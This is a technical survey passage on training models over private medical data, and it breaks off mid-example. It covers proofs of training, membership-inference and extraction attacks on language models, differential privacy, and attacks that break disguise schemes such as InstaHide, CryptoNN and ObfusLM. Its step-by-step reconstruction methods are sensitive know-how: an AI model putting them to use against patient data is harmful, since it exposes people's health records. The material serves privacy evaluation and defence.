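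Proofs of training are much more advanced when the trainer can read the data. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, prove every operation in a LoRA fine-tuning step for language models with up to 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster steps. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proving every training step of a large model impractical. In their protocol, the trainer commits to the finished model, an auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them.

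| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lasagne* | A computation on ciphertexts | None; about a million operations | 6–12 minutes |
| *zkLoRA* | One fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | Not stated | 17–31 seconds |
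| *zkLLMPoT* | The finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a step in *zkLoRA* takes about 1,000 times as long to prove as to run. The paraphrase job would need more than 18,000 such steps, which would take about 53 days to prove for a model with 13 billion weights, not counting the commitments. The client can check a step much faster, in less than four seconds.

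These systems hide the data from whoever checks the proof, while encrypted training hides it from the trainer. A client that wants both needs a proof about the computation on ciphertexts, and the two slowdowns might multiply. If proving made the 8.7-day paraphrase job 1,000 times slower, it would take about 24 years on one GPU.

Proofs also have limits that more speed would not remove. A proof shows that the server ran the agreed program, but it does not protect against a backdoor that the provider wrote into that program. Proofs also usually take the training data as given, as *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes, though this matters less for a hospital that encrypted the data itself and can keep fingerprints of its ciphertexts.

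Repeating some of the work takes much less computation than proving all of it. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the model at each training step and rerun a random sample of steps to check them. With these checks, training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long. Their system works on unencrypted data, but the same method should also work on ciphertexts. Homomorphic computation normally uses no randomness once the keys exist, so a second provider running the same software should get identical ciphertexts. It also uses no secret key, so the second provider would learn no more about the patients than the first.

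If the first provider skips a tenth of the 1,150 steps and the second reruns 58 of the 1,150, or 5%, the chance that the second misses every skipped step is about 0.2%. Sampling is much weaker against a provider that runs every step honestly except one, in which it swaps in a different model. That provider would escape detection 95% of the time. Rerunning the whole job would catch the swap too, if the two companies do not collude, but it would double the cost, and the client would have to wait for the comparison before decrypting anything.

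## What does the trained model reveal once it is decrypted?

Encrypted training cannot hide what the finished model contains. To be useful to the client, the decrypted model has to match the one ordinary training would have produced, apart from small errors. If the ordinary model would have memorised part of a patient's record, the decrypted model will too.

Suppose the hospital trains a small text model on its notes, and one line reads "Anna Keller, follow-up for hepatitis". No other line mentions Keller. After the words "Anna Keller, follow-up for", the model chooses between "hepatitis" and "asthma". A single weight w, put through the sigmoid function, gives the probability p of "hepatitis". The weight starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. Each pass over the notes applies the training step from section 3, which with a learning rate of 1 is

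new w = w + (1 − p)

After one pass w is 0.5 and p is 0.62. After ten passes w is 2.26 and p is 0.91.

A server can do all of this on ciphertexts without learning anything about Keller. The hospital then decrypts the model and installs it on the ward computers, and anyone who types "Anna Keller, follow-up for" will probably get "hepatitis".

### Finding out who was in the data

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in the training data. How much this matters depends on the data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so membership reveals a diagnosis. For our readmission model, membership reveals only a past hospital stay.

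The attack dates from 2017. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow" models on data they controlled, so they knew which records each model had seen and could learn how a model's confidence differs between seen and unseen records. A stronger version, the likelihood ratio attack, makes this comparison separately for each record. Suppose models trained with Keller's record have a loss of about 0.2 on it, and models trained without it have a loss of about 0.9. If the hospital's model has a loss of 0.25 on the record, it was probably in the training data.

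Researchers often score these attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random one not used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Even strong membership inference attacks do poorly on pretrained language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights. With the usual single pass over a dataset matched to the model's size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was only 0.553 for the largest model. But training a 44-million-weight model on half the data for two passes raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Fine-tuning, the kind of training currently feasible under encryption, normally uses small datasets and repeated passes.

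Fine-tuned models are more exposed. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that compares the fine-tuned model's loss on each token with that of the original pretrained model. The attack slides short windows along the text and counts each window as a vote for or against membership, because a few unusual tokens dominate an average over the whole text and make it unreliable. Across eleven datasets, its average AUC was 0.839, against 0.754 for the best earlier attack. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, it found 14.6% of the members.

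Membership inference is less alarming if the attacker has no idea whom to suspect. Suppose 5,000 of a city's 500,000 residents are in the training data, and the attacker tests everyone. The attack flags 730 members and 4,950 outsiders, so only about one in eight of the people flagged is in the data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) similarly argues that the attack is a threat only if it has very high precision and the data meets strict conditions that are often unlikely to hold.

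Some tests on medical models support the view that trained models leak little about their training data. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), an attack could not clearly tell people whose records were used in training from people whose records were not, even when given 1,024 tokens of a person's medical history. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) found "limited but measurable" leakage from a model that answers clinical questions.

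Averages can hide the patients at most risk, however. Knolle and colleagues measured the risk to each patient in seven large clinical datasets of medical images, heart traces and health records. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, attacks on the most exposed individuals succeeded almost without error. Larger models left more patients this exposed, and people with rare diseases and members of racial minorities were among the groups at higher risk. The sceptics' point about precision holds for a random resident, but it should not reassure a patient whose record stands out.

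A model that memorises patient records can also do harm without any attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that including a patient's past records in training shifts the model's predictions on that patient's future records, even when the patient's health has since changed. Any harm would likely fall on the people who contributed the data, because the model may partly be recognising the patient instead of the disease.

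### Getting the data itself back

Extraction attacks recover the text of training records. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could reproduce passages from its training data word for word, and Nasr and colleagues later showed the same for commercial chatbots.

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested the Pythia language models on 500 documents from their public pretraining data, each containing a real email address or phone number. The test gave each model the text just before the address or number and sampled 32 continuations. It counted a leak only if a continuation contained the exact address or number and the model did not also produce it after unrelated text. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, leaked 83 of the 500, or 16.6%, and the smallest, with 410 million, leaked 5.6%. Removing near-duplicate documents before training made no detectable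 difference. Maricato also found that, on average, sampling the models' output was no better at detecting whether a document was in the training data than a classifier that used the documents but not the model, so an audit that reported only this average would have missed all 83 leaks.

In fine-tuning, how often a detail is repeated matters most to whether it leaks. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in training data, each between 1 and 50 times, and used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 1 to 2 billion weights. Phone numbers that appeared once almost never leaked. Llama-3.2-1B, the model in Frery and colleagues' encrypted protocol from section 4, leaked 16% of those that appeared five times, 64% at ten times and 95% at twenty. In a hospital, a chronically ill patient's phone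 number could easily appear in twenty letters.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the outcome of training. Let M be the training procedure, including its random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, often 10⁻⁵. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that Keller was in the data by at most e^ε.

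| ε | Odds multiply by at most | A 1% suspicion rises to at most | A 50% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

These limits apply to one record. If Keller has ten records, the argument applies to each one, so the limit on the odds becomes e^(10ε), or about 22,000 for ε = 1. A hospital should therefore define the unit of protection as all of a patient's records.

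The usual way to achieve differential privacy is to change the gradient step, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes. Suppose a mini-batch has two records with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), and the clipping limit C is 1.

1. The server computes each record's gradient separately.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than C to length C. The first has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
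3. It adds up the gradients to get (0.9, 1.2), then adds random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to each number, where σ sets the level of privacy. With noise of (−0.7, 0.4), the sum is (0.2, 1.6).
4. It divides by the number of records and uses the result, (0.1, 0.8), for the step.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, so noise proportional to C can hide the change. This noise badly distorts an average over two records but would hardly affect an average over thousands.

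Noor and colleagues repeated their experiment with clipping alone and with full differential privacy at ε = 5. They also measured accuracy on MNLI, a task with three possible answers, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Repetitions before half the values leak: ordinary training | With clipping only | With differential privacy | MNLI accuracy: ordinary | MNLI accuracy: differentially private |
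|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached | 87% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma-1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 54% | 32% |

With differential privacy, all 9,600 extraction attempts failed, but the models lost a lot of accuracy, and VaultGemma did no better than guessing. Georg Kaissis, one of the researchers on the medical study, says in its press release (TUM, 2026) that differential privacy does not affect the model's calculations, which is clearly too optimistic for these language models.

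The protection in this experiment was also better than the guarantee. At ε = 5, the formula permits a large leak even for a value that appears once, and a larger one for a value that appears fifty times. A stronger attack might find more leakage. In Marek, Rossi and colleagues' *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026), a weaker membership attack on models fine-tuned with LoRA at ε = 8 scored an average AUC of 0.51 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A stronger attack on the same models scored 0.64 on data unlike the pretraining data and 0.71 on data that resembled it.

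### Why clipping is expensive under encryption

The server has to clip each record's gradient before averaging the gradients. To clip one, it computes the gradient's length, compares it with the threshold C and divides. Under CKKS, the square root, comparison and division all need polynomial approximations. In Zhou and colleagues' design for logistic regression, clipping uses 15 of the 24 levels in each training step.

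The approximations can also fail. If a gradient's length falls outside the range the designer planned for, the "clipped" gradient may be longer than C. The noise is then too small to guarantee privacy, and the failure goes undetected by the server. In one of Zhou and colleagues' runs, a square-root approximation with too narrow a range made training diverge after ten steps.

### Private training without clipping

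Zhou and colleagues avoid clipping. The client draws all the random noise in advance, one set for each training step, and encrypts it along with the data. The server adds one set to the gradient at each step, then returns the encrypted model. If the server drew the noise itself, it would know the noise, and the guarantee would not hold against the provider. The client might not notice if the provider left the noise out, so the provider still has to be honest. The noise doesn't protect the secret key, because it is part of the message rather than the decryption error. A client that publishes the weights also needs the countermeasures from section 5.

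In logistic regression, a record's exact gradient is (p − y)x, where p − y always lies between −1 and 1. Zhou and colleagues scale every feature to the same range, so with m features the gradient's length is at most √m, or about 3.2 for ten features. This limit no longer holds when a polynomial replaces the sigmoid, because p can then fall outside the range 0 to 1. The polynomial in section 3 gave a "probability" of −8.2 at z = 8.

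The polynomial is safe as long as z stays in its range, and z stays in range if the weights stay small. To keep them small, Zhou and colleagues add a barrier to f(w), the average loss that training tries to reduce:

f(w) − λ ln(Θ − ‖w‖²)

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, Θ is its ceiling, and λ is a small constant. The barrier grows without limit as ‖w‖² approaches Θ. In each step it pulls the weights towards zero with strength 2λ/(Θ − ‖w‖²). With Θ = 10 and λ = 0.001, the strength is 0.0002 when ‖w‖² is 1, which hardly affects training, and 0.2 when ‖w‖² is 9.99.

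The server approximates the barrier's division with another polynomial, once per step rather than once per record, and in parallel with the gradient. The barrier takes six levels and the gradient eight, so the barrier adds no levels to the step. With one more level for updating the weights, a step takes nine levels instead of 24.

The privacy proof first shows that the weights stay bounded. Well below the ceiling, one step can move them only a limited distance. Close to it, the barrier's pull outweighs the gradient and the noise, so the weights cannot grow further. The bound holds throughout training with probability at least 1 − 2δ/3, which lets the designer fix the polynomial's range before seeing any data. The noise for each weight then needs a standard deviation of

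σ = 2Δ√(T ln(3/δ)) / (εN), with Δ = 2(1 + e)√m

for N records, T steps and a polynomial whose error is at most e. For ten features, 1,000 steps, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and e = 0.05, this gives 0.03 with 50,000 records and 1.5 with 1,000 records. The average gradient is at most about 3.2 long, so noise of 1.5 on every weight would ruin most steps. A large hospital could use this method, but a small clinic probably could not.

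### Does the approximate training converge?

The polynomial gradient is the exact gradient of a different function, g. The server therefore minimises g, although the client wants the minimum of f. Zhou and colleagues' convergence theorem, in its version without noise, bounds the damage under these assumptions:

- The gradients of f and g differ by at most ζ, and their values by at most α.
- g is β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β.
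- f is μ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, like a bowl with no flat stretches.

The learning rate is 1/β. The number of steps is T = 2β(g(w₀) − L)/ρ², where w₀ is the starting point, L is a lower bound on g, and ρ is a tolerance that the designer chooses. The final weights w_T then satisfy

f(w_T) − f(w*) ≤ 2α + (ρ + ζ)²/(2μ)

where w* is the true minimum of f.

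The proof is short. Every step lowers g, and g cannot fall below L, so at some step the gradient of g must have length at most ρ. At that point the gradient of f has length at most ρ + ζ. In a strongly convex function, a small gradient means the point is close to the minimum, which gives the second term. Later steps keep lowering g, and since f and g differ by at most α, those steps can raise f by at most 2α.

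The guarantee depends heavily on μ. With α = 0.01 and ρ = ζ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees a final loss within 0.07 of the minimum if μ is 0.1. But logistic regression is not always strongly convex on its own. The barrier adds curvature of 2λ/Θ, which is 0.0002 for the values above. If that were the only curvature, the theorem would guarantee only a loss within 25 of the minimum, even though a model that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69.

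A second theorem covers training with noise and replaces μ with an average curvature ν. It bounds the expected squared distance from the true minimum by the sum of a term that shrinks with every step, a term proportional to ζ², and a noise term of 2ηmσ²/ν, where η is the learning rate. The ζ² term in the last line of the proof is about twice as large as in the theorem's statement, but this doesn't change the overall conclusion.

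### How well it works

The theorem's guarantee can be almost meaningless in practice, so the experiments matter more. Zhou and colleagues trained logistic regressions at ε = 1 to predict income (the Adult dataset), reoffending (Compas) and credit default (Credit), and to tell handwritten 3s from 8s (MNIST). Over 100 runs on unencrypted data, their method was more accurate than standard private training with clipping on Adult and Credit, and at most 1.61 percentage points less accurate on Compas and MNIST.

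The encrypted version was run on two of the datasets. On the digits it reached 93.97% accuracy, against 95.79% for unencrypted private training, and this 1.82-point gap is the largest reported. On Credit it reached 77.99%, which is not very informative because about 22% of the people in that dataset defaulted, so a model that always predicted repayment would be right about 78% of the time.

At 128-bit security, a training step on about 100 digit images took 350 seconds on 50 processor threads without clipping, compared with 1,814 seconds with clipping. Even without clipping, 100 steps would take almost ten hours.

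The client could avoid encrypted noise by adding noise once, to the decrypted weights. Zhou and colleagues tested this too, and accuracy on the digits fell to 74%. Noise added only once has to be much larger, whereas noise spread over many steps partly averages out.

The guarantee has two gaps. Zhou and colleagues compressed the digit images with a method that learns from the data, and they did not count that step in the privacy budget. More importantly, the proof covers only smooth, convex objectives, which excludes neural networks. So it does not apply to the encrypted fine-tuning of language models in section 4, where memorisation is a greater concern.

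### Keeping the model encrypted

The client could instead leave the model encrypted and decrypt only its answers, as in Rho and colleagues' design. Nobody can then search the weights for traces of patient data, and the hospital decides who may query the model.

Keeping the model encrypted rules out publishing it, sharing it with another hospital without also sharing the key, and running it at normal speed. Zhou and colleagues point out that sharing the key with trusted users amounts to closed access, which defeats their aim of releasing models publicly. Several hospitals can also train a model together and leave it encrypted, as section 8 explains.

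The model's answers leak information too. Knolle and colleagues note that untrusted users can attack a model's training data by observing its predictions, and the extraction attacks above needed only generated text. If the hospital put an encrypted model behind a public website, someone could still prompt it with "Anna Keller, follow-up for". Keeping the model encrypted helps only if the hospital also restricts who can use it.

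### Whose data does the guarantee cover?

Most private fine-tuning starts from a model that someone else pretrained on public data without differential privacy. This is appealing because, according to *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), developers have privately fine-tuned language models such as BERT and GPT-2 with only modest losses in quality.

*Position* (2022), a critique of this approach, questions whether such a model should be called private. The guarantee covers the hospital's records but not personal details from the web pages used for pretraining, and Maricato's 83 leaks came from that kind of data. Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce earlier training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) reports that researchers recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it on other data.

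The critique also argues that the best pretrained models are too large for users to run themselves, so private fine-tuning pushes people to send their data to a company that can run them, which could be a net loss for privacy. Encrypted training would answer that objection if it worked for large models.

Pretraining with differential privacy would protect the people on the web pages as well. The developers of VaultGemma did this, but after ordinary fine-tuning it scored 54% on MNLI, against 75% for Gemma-3-1B, a model of similar size from the same family. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee also does not cover data added later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without differential privacy, it leaked 46% of the email addresses and phone numbers that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

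## Do cheaper ways of disguising training data work?

They mostly do not work. Several designs let a server train at nearly normal speed on data that looks like noise to a person, but researchers have recovered much of the original data from the best-known ones. These designs are appealing because encrypted training is roughly 100,000 times slower than ordinary training, and ordinary software that could learn from scrambled records would avoid that slowdown.

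Disguising training data is difficult because a model learns from regularities in the data, and an attacker can use the same regularities. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026) states that a transformation of medical text has to conceal the content and still preserve enough regularity for a model to learn from.

### InstaHide

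The best-known scheme comes from Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*. It works on images, so suppose the hospital wants to train on chest X-rays. To disguise one X-ray, it does the following:

1. It picks a second X-ray from its own collection and a few pictures from a large public one, such as ImageNet. The total number of images is k, usually 4 or 6.
2. It picks random weights that add up to 1 and computes the weighted sum of the images, pixel by pixel. It mixes the labels of the two X-rays with the same weights.
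3. It flips the sign of each pixel at random. (Pixel values here run from −1 to 1.)

Suppose a pixel is 0.8 in the X-ray and −0.2, 0.4 and −0.1 in the other three images, and the images are mixed with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The mixture is 0.33, and the sign flip may turn it into −0.33. On the next pass through the data, the hospital disguises the same X-ray again with fresh random choices. The method adds less than 5% to the computation and lowers accuracy slightly.

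Huang and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to search an enormous number of combinations of public images. In December 2020 the scheme won second place in the Bell Labs Prize, worth $50,000 according to Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*. Carlini, Deng and colleagues had already broken it in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020).

### How the attack works

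The attack starts by dropping all the signs. Since each flip is random, it destroys only the original sign, and the attacker can treat −0.33 as 0.33. Huang and colleagues mention this equivalence in a footnote.

Next, the attacker works out which disguised images share an X-ray. Carlini and colleagues trained a neural network on public images to judge whether two disguised images share a source, and it was right 91% of the time. Comparing each image with four others from a suspected group raised its accuracy to 96%.

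The attacker then needs the weights, and the mixed labels reveal most of them. Dividing an encoded value by its weight gives an estimate of the original pixel. If one encoding gives 0.33 with a weight of 0.4, the estimate is about 0.83. If another gives 0.23 with a weight of 0.3, it is about 0.77. Averaging the two gives 0.80 and reduces the error, because the other images in each mix behave like random noise and partly cancel. The real attack solves for all the images at once and then corrects the colours with a small neural network.

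Huang and colleagues published a challenge with 100 private images, each disguised 50 times with k = 6. Carlini and colleagues recovered close copies of all 100. They report that this took under an hour, but the leaderboard of the *InstaHide Challenge* (2020) lists two GPU-hours and two CPU-hours, plus ten GPU-hours of preparation. *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020) puts the cost of renting the GPU at less than $20.

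Mixing in more images does not help, because the sum of many public images looks even more like random noise. Disguising each image only once makes the attack harder, but Carlini and colleagues found another method for that case, assuming the attacker has the public images. With k = 4, it identified all three public images in 69% of cases, so the attacker could subtract them.

### The designers' reply

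InstaHide's designers replied that they never meant it to be as strong as RSA, and that the attack was not yet cost-effective in the intended settings. They also proposed pretraining on public images, so that training needs fewer passes over the private ones, and pointed out that in many applications an attacker would see only gradients computed from the disguised images. Carlini objects that the comparison with RSA appeared only after the attack. The paper is consistent with his account, since the version that includes the comparison also mentions the attack in a footnote.

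The argument about gradients does not help a hospital that uploads disguised images to a provider, because the provider then has the disguised images themselves. Variants of InstaHide have also been broken. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that randomly altering the images before mixing them defeats Carlini and colleagues' attack, but then broke that version with a new attack.

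### A limit on all such schemes

Carlini and colleagues also proved that no scheme of this kind can hide data as well as encryption does. The provider can train a model on the disguised records, as intended, and test it on patients whose outcomes it already knows. If the model is right more than half the time, the provider can tell a dataset with correct labels from one with every label reversed.

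The proof then turns one dataset into the other through a series of intermediate datasets, replacing one record at a time with another that has the same label. The small differences must add up to the whole difference, so the provider must be able to detect at least one swap with an advantage of about 1/(3n) for n records. For 1,000 records that is only 0.0003, but unlike the advantage against real encryption, it does not shrink as keys get longer. The argument does not apply to homomorphic encryption, because the trained model is itself a ciphertext and the server cannot test it.

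A second theorem shows that more information leaks when the same disguised data can train models for many different questions. An attacker who can disguise their own images could train 20 models, each to predict the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question about a disguised X-ray. If each model is right 90% of the time, the predictions match the true patient on about 18 questions and an unrelated patient on about 10. Neither theorem shows how to rebuild a record, so the practical danger depends on attacks on particular schemes.

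### Scrambled pictures

Learnable image encryption scrambles each image with a secret key but leaves enough structure for a neural network to learn from. In the first such scheme, by Masayuki Tanaka, the client divides the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, shuffles the colour values within each block, and inverts some of them, so that 57 becomes 255 − 57 = 198. The client scrambles every block in the same way, so identical blocks are still identical to each other afterwards, and the scheme fails the guessing game from section 2.

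In *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, Chang and Case (2020) completely recovered Tanaka's scrambled images. Their attack needed at most sixteen tiny test images encrypted under the same key. Tanaka had described scrambled images as "not exactly encrypted".

A later scheme scrambles each pixel separately by shuffling its red, green and blue values and reversing some of them (v becomes 255 − v), with a new key for each image. Chang and Case's attack needs only the scrambled image. Suppose the attacker has decoded a pixel as (200, 150, 90), and the scrambled pixel beside it is (163, 202, 104). The attacker tries all 48 combinations of the six possible orders and eight possible patterns of reversal. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the attacker picks the closest match, (202, 151, 92). Repeating this across the image reveals recognisable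 objects.

Newer schemes also shuffle the positions of the blocks. MaungMaung and Kiya (2023), in *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, attacked these schemes by training image generators on pairs of ordinary and scrambled faces. The generated faces often had the right skin colour, gender, beard or glasses. A program that identifies 40 facial attributes was 80% accurate on these faces, compared with 92% on the original photographs. But always giving the more common answer for each attribute would also be about 80% accurate, because most of the attributes are rare. On one scheme with 16 × 16 blocks, the attack produced little more than an average face.

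In *Beyond Classification*, Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (2026) found another leak. They trained a network to put the shuffled pieces of scrambled images back in order. It often succeeded when the key stayed the same, but its accuracy fell to about chance when they changed the key, so it had learned regularities that the key introduced. They also warn that the usual measures of how scrambled an image looks do not show that it resists reconstruction.

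Researchers still propose new schemes. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) multiplies every block of an image by the same secret matrix. Anyone who knows the originals of enough disguised blocks could find the matrix by solving linear equations.

### Functional encryption

Functional encryption is a precisely defined form of cryptography. A functional key lets its holder learn only one chosen function of the encrypted data, whereas an ordinary secret key lets its holder decrypt everything. For neural networks, the function is usually an inner product, the weighted sum that each unit in the first layer computes.

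In CryptoNN, a 2019 system, the client encrypts its records and the server receives functional keys that let it decrypt the first layer's weighted sums. The server then runs most of the remaining network on unencrypted numbers, which makes training much faster than with homomorphic encryption. *Functional Encryption in Secure Neural Network Training* (Ioniță and Ioniță, 2025) showed that these sums can reveal the records.

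Take the patient from section 3, whose record is (1, 2). The server does not know the record, but it knows the weights of two units and learns both sums:

0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂ = 0.5

0.3x₁ − 0.1x₂ = 0.1

The only solution is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Each key revealed exactly what it was supposed to, and the server followed the protocol. If the first layer has at least as many units as the record has fields, the server can normally recover the whole record. For a hospital with 40 fields per patient, a first layer of 40 units would normally expose the patient records.

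With fewer units, many solutions are possible, but for images the attacker can also assume that each pixel is close to the average of its neighbours. Ioniță and Ioniță tested this on images of 1,024 pixels with 500 units in the first layer, and the assumption cut the reconstruction error by about three quarters. Reconstructing each image took 80 to 400 milliseconds on an ordinary computer. The assumption does not work for text or categories such as diagnoses. However, training changes the weights, so new keys for the same record can give the attacker more equations. Ioniță and Ioniță describe this attack but did not implement it.

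They propose two repairs, both of which hide the first layer's weights from the server:

- The client chooses the weights and encrypts them as well as the data, using a form of functional encryption that hides the function. The server computes the sums and sends back gradients, and the client updates the weights. This form of encryption is very slow.
- The client computes the first layer itself, without encryption, and sends only the sums.

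The second repair is much faster, but it protects records only because the server has too few equations to solve for them. For one patient with 40 fields and a first layer of 64 units, the server sees 64 numbers and has to find 2,600 (the 40 fields and 2,560 weights). But all patients in a mini-batch share the same weights, so if the server already knew the records of 40 suitable patients in the batch, it could solve for the weights and then for the other patients' records. That condition is hard to meet, but homomorphic encryption doesn't have this weakness.

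### Disguised text for language models

In similar designs for language models, the client turns each token into its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, and disguises the embeddings before sending them to the server. The client may secretly renumber the vocabulary, blend the embeddings of several tokens, or add noise. The server then fine-tunes or runs the model on the disguised embeddings.

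Huang, Hong and Wei (2026) tested nine of these defences in *DeepInvert*. Their attacker disguises public text in the same way, imitating the client's secret choices as far as it can, and trains a network to reverse the process. It then trains the network further on the client's own disguised text, rewarding guesses that stay consistent when parts of the input are masked. Against ObfusLM, a 2025 scheme, the attack recovered 73.5% of the tokens in film reviews, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack. From a medical question, it recovered the patient's age, sex, emergency department visit and antidepressant, but got her temperature and pulse wrong.

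ObfusLM's privacy setting for the film reviews was ε = 0.1. If that were a guarantee for each whole text under the definition in section 6, recovery on this scale would be impossible, so the guarantee must cover something narrower. Some defences that add noise kept recovery low and still worked for simple tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. On tasks that need more detail, they either leaked the text or ruined the model.

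Other work from 2026 points the same way:

- *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (2026) proposes a learned disguise for a large open model and includes its designers' own attack, which recovers every content token by submitting chosen inputs.
- *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recommends treating the numbers in a model's last layer as being as sensitive as the text itself.
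- *NOIR* (2026), a system for code-writing models, warns that a cloud provider can use the gradients from fine-tuning to rebuild training data, and adds a separate defence against this.

### A test for products

A client considering a product for "training on encrypted data" can ask three questions.

**Who can decrypt what?** The answer should cover the records, labels, gradients, intermediate results and finished model, and who makes the keys and the disguising software. In *OSNIP* (2026), for example, a trusted third party trains the program that disguises the client's text. If the provider's ordinary software can read the loss or the model, Carlini and colleagues' first theorem implies that the product cannot be as strong as homomorphic encryption.

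A privacy claim needs a stated definition that is specific enough for someone to prove the claim wrong. Carlini's main complaint about InstaHide was that its claim was too vague for that. The definition also has to cover realistic attackers. *Bit-ViP* (2026), a scheme for uploading disguised images, excludes attacks that use generative models to produce a plausible original, though MaungMaung and Kiya had demonstrated this kind of attack three years earlier.

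A lack of known attacks on a scheme is weak evidence that it is secure if nobody has had a fair chance to break it. According to Carlini, InstaHide's challenge came out four months after the scheme did, and his team solved it within a week.

| Scheme | What the server can read | Stated protection | Public attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption with CKKS | Size and timing of the job | The guessing game in section 2 | Key recovery if the client shares decrypted results |
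| InstaHide | Mixed images and labels, the model | No precise definition | Close copies of the images |
| Tanaka's scheme | Scrambled images, the model | Hides what a person can see | Full recovery with chosen images |
| CryptoNN | First-layer sums and weights | Covers the ciphertexts, not what the sums reveal | Full recovery if the first layer is wide enough |
| ObfusLM | Disguised embeddings | A value of ε | 73.5% of tokens in one test |

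Knowing that a method uses a strong cipher is not enough to answer any of these questions. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction* tests several methods for clinical text, one of which applies AES, an excellent cipher, to each token separately, in a mode that always turns the same input into the same output. The provider could count the repeated codes, as with the readmission column in section 2, and here it could also see which codes appear beside each other.

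## Is it safer to involve several servers, or keep data with its owners?

Both approaches are much faster than encrypted training, but each requires trust that encrypted training does not. A hospital can split its records between two servers, which train a model together without either being able to read a record. But if the servers combine what they hold, they can read every record. Or several hospitals can keep their records and send a coordinator only the resulting changes to a shared model. The coordinator can often reconstruct records from these changes unless the hospitals hide the changes too.

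### Splitting a number in two

Secure multi-party computation is a family of protocols in which several parties compute on data that none of them can read alone. Most training systems of this kind use secret sharing. To share the number 42, the hospital works modulo 1,000, which means keeping only the last three digits. It gives server A a random number, say 617, and gives server B 42 − 617 = −575, which is 425 modulo 1,000. The shares add up to 1,042, which is 42 modulo 1,000. Server A learns nothing about 42 from 617, because B's share could be any number. This is true however much computing power A has, whereas the security of homomorphic encryption depends on a mathematical problem staying hard to solve.

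Adding shared numbers is easy. If the hospital splits 15 into the shares 308 and 707, A adds its two shares to get 925 and B adds its two to get 132. These sum to 1,057, which becomes 57 when the thousands digit is dropped.

To multiply, the servers use a triple made up of two random numbers, u and v, and their product z. Each server receives only a share of each number in advance, so neither has the full numbers.

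| Value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|
| a = 42 | 617 | 425 |
| b = 15 | 308 | 707 |
| u = 12 | 500 | 512 |
| v = 7 | 900 | 107 |
| z = 84 | 321 | 763 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of u from its share of a, and its share of v from its share of b. They exchange the results and learn that a − u = 30 and b − v = 8.
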